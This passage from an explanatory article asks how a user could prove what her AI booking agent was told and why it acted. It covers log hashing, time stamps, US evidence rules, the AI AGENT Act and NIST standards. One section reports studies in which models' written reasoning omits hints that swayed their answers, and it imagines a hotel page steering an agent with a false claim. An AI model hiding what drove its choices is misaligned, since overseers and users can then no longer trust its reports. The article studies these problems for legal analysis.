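If someone changes Monday's instruction on Friday, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But a provider that controls the whole log can recompute all of them. Someone outside the company therefore needs a copy of an earlier hash.

A trusted time stamp proves that a text existed by a certain time. The provider sends a hash of the text, not the text itself, to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both. Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a "qualified" time stamp from a supervised service is accurate. If the provider had stamped Monday's log that evening, it couldn't later insert a line in which Maya accepts a nonrefundable room without the log failing to match the stamp.

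Neither technique shows that an entry was true or complete when the provider wrote it. If the provider's software never recorded the word "quiet", the time stamp will protect a log that omits it.

### Is the agent's explanation evidence?

If Maya asks her agent on Friday why it booked a nonrefundable room above a nightclub, its answer will be very weak evidence of why it did so. It might answer that it had put price first. A human travel agent who gave that answer would be recalling a decision, but a language model generates a new answer from the text in its context. The provider may even have replaced the model since Wednesday.

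Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. That text is better evidence because it is written before the dispute, but it can leave out what drove the choice. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the hint was information the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access, the rates were 41% and 19%.

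Another test found far fewer problems. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote plausible arguments for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test detects contradictions, while the earlier one checked whether models mentioned a planted influence, which is closer to what happens when a hotel's page steers an agent.

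Newer models may be more open about such influences, and nobody has shown that these rates carry over to shopping. But the 25% figure gives an idea of how little silence proves. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a false claim on Casa Verde's page swayed the agent, and the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the claim. If a swayed agent mentions the cause a quarter of the time and an unswayed one never does, the chance falls only to

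(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%.

Reasoning is more useful as evidence when it mentions a specific claim. If it includes "the 110-euro room is full", the investigator knows which claim to check against the hotel's records.

Repeating the decision would be better still. An expert could give the same model the saved pages a hundred times with the false claim and a hundred times without it. If the agent chose the 145-euro room in 90 of the first hundred runs and 5 of the second hundred, that would be strong evidence that the claim influenced the choice, whatever reasons the agent gave. The expert would need the original pages, the agent's instructions and the exact version of the model, and the provider may not have kept all three.

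### Getting the records into court

A dispute over 280 euros would probably go to the bank's complaints team or a small claims court, where formal rules of evidence matter little, but they matter more for a company whose agent has spent $40,000. The American federal rules are a useful example because a committee of judges and lawyers has been trying to adapt them to AI.

A party must first offer enough proof that a record is what the party claims. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party do this for machine output by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that the rule confuses whether a record is genuine with whether it is reliable. For example, a log of Maya's booking could easily be genuine but inaccurate.

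Hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party uses to prove that its content is true, is generally inadmissible. This rule shouldn't exclude Maya's instruction, "Find me a quiet room", because it is a request and doesn't assert a fact. Rule 803(3) also has an exception for statements of what a person intended at the time. Neither reason applies to her Friday email saying she had asked for quiet, because it reports a past event.

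The rule fits the agent's own statements badly. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) notes that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap where ordinary witnesses repeat what an AI system told them. He writes, in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. By the same logic, an employee of Maya's provider might testify that the agent had said it made its choice because she wanted a low price.

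The committee proposed Rule 707 to address such problems. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* quotes the version published in 2025, which covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness. Evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to meet the reliability standards for such testimony. After public comments, the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and added a duty to notify the other side. The revised draft normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output.

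The rule would matter most for the repeated runs, since interpreting them clearly requires an expert. It probably wouldn't cover a log entry recording that the agent booked a room at 14:10, because the entry contains no expert opinion. It might not cover the agent's explanation either, because a human who explains a personal choice is an ordinary witness.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 isn't close to taking effect. The comment period ended on 16 February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, and in May the committee held the draft for further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference for the autumn and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible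 effective date more than three years away. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as moving towards shelving the project.

### When the log belongs to the other side

The provider may hold the best evidence of its own agent's mistake. Goodwin expects disputes between users and providers to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Maya may remember what she said, but the only proof of it is likely to be on the provider's servers, along with almost all the information about what the agent understood and what records exist.

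If Maya sues the provider, she can use its log against it, because the hearsay rule doesn't protect a party from its own statements. A provider that offers its log in its own defence faces more suspicion. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried to use its engineer's report on an accident as a routine business record. The Supreme Court refused to allow this because the report was mainly useful for litigation, not for running a railway. Unlike that report, a log that software writes during every booking is routine, but a summary that the provider prepares after Maya complains looks much more like the engineer's report.

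Deletion is harder for Maya to deal with. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act against a party that loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them once it should have expected a lawsuit. The court may presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. If a provider routinely deletes logs after 30 days and first hears from Maya on day 40, it probably hasn't broken this rule. As soon as she discovers the problem, she should ask the provider in writing to keep everything.

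If Maya's dispute is with the hotel or the bank, the provider isn't a party, but it has a stake in the outcome because a finding that its agent misread her could lead to a claim against it. Providers could remove much of the doubt by sending users a time-stamped copy of the instruction and the limits on the day they approve them, so that users have their evidence before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

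### What the AI AGENT Act would require

A bill introduced by US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia on 21 July 2026, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would make record-keeping a legal duty for some agents. According to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the bill would let trusted agents into major online platforms, require them to act in users' best interests and create a registry at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Users could appoint a "custodial user agent", whose authority would have to be documented, limited and revocable.

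The U.S. Senate's discussion draft from June, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require an agent to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request. The agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission. The FTC would have to ensure that users can easily revoke an agent's authority and that the platform is notified promptly. Maya's cancellation on Tuesday could then reach a booking platform before Wednesday.

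The draft also forbids an agent from acting against the user's directions or "reasonable expectations", and a provider's terms of service can't remove that duty. This goes further than any mandate, because it could protect Maya's wish for quiet and perhaps even the refund she never mentioned. But she would have to prove what her directions were, and the duty to keep records covers the agent's actions, not her instructions. The draft gives the records to the user and doesn't mention the hotel or the bank.

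It also covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. A large booking site might qualify, but Casa Verde's own website would not.

Luitel points out that the introduced bill doesn't expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across companies, so the shirt dispute could still happen. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials acts without permission. The bill also doesn't deal with agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. It is pending before the Senate's commerce committee. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observed that the June draft depended on privacy and security protections that didn't exist yet.

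### NIST starts with agents inside companies

The bill would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or write standards for delegation, revocation and auditable records. The June draft gives it 180 days. NIST launched a related effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, on 17 February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

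That month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last for only one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The answers would affect Maya's evidence. For example, if an agent's identity included its model version, an expert would know which version to test. The request for comments also asked about auditing and non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny an act.

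The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk scheduled for 10 November on NIST's next steps. NIST has also begun a series of posts on the subject. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October.

However, the concept paper proposes starting with agents inside organisations, where one company can see and control most of the systems involved. Luitel notes that it leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Maya's agent comes from outside Casa Verde, so the first results may not help either party much.

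### How much should anyone keep?

A complete record of Maya's booking would include her voice, her travel dates, the hotels she rejected and every page her agent opened. Over a year, such records could reveal her health, her relationships and when her home is empty. A thief or an advertiser would find them valuable, and most would never be needed in a dispute.

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act bars agents from using this data for advertising or profiling and exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete. That exemption protects the user's privacy, but it would also let a dishonest user erase an instruction and then deny giving it. European data protection law handles this conflict better because it gives people a right to have their data erased but makes an exception for data that someone needs for a legal claim.

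Most of the record can stay with the user. Maya's device could keep an encrypted copy of her words and the pages the agent read, while an outside service held only a time-stamped hash. As in AP2, the software should add a random value before hashing so that nobody can use the hash to check guesses about the record's contents. In a dispute, she could reveal the relevant part and prove that it hadn't changed.

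This arrangement gives Maya control over evidence that might count against her. If she refused to open a record still on her device, a hotel could reasonably ask a court to draw conclusions from her refusal. She might also lose the device, so it would be sensible to keep a second encrypted copy elsewhere.

The copies should last as long as someone can still bring a dispute, which could be 13 months under PSD2's reporting deadline. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days protects Maya's privacy, but she may not see the charge until day 40, when the logs are already gone.
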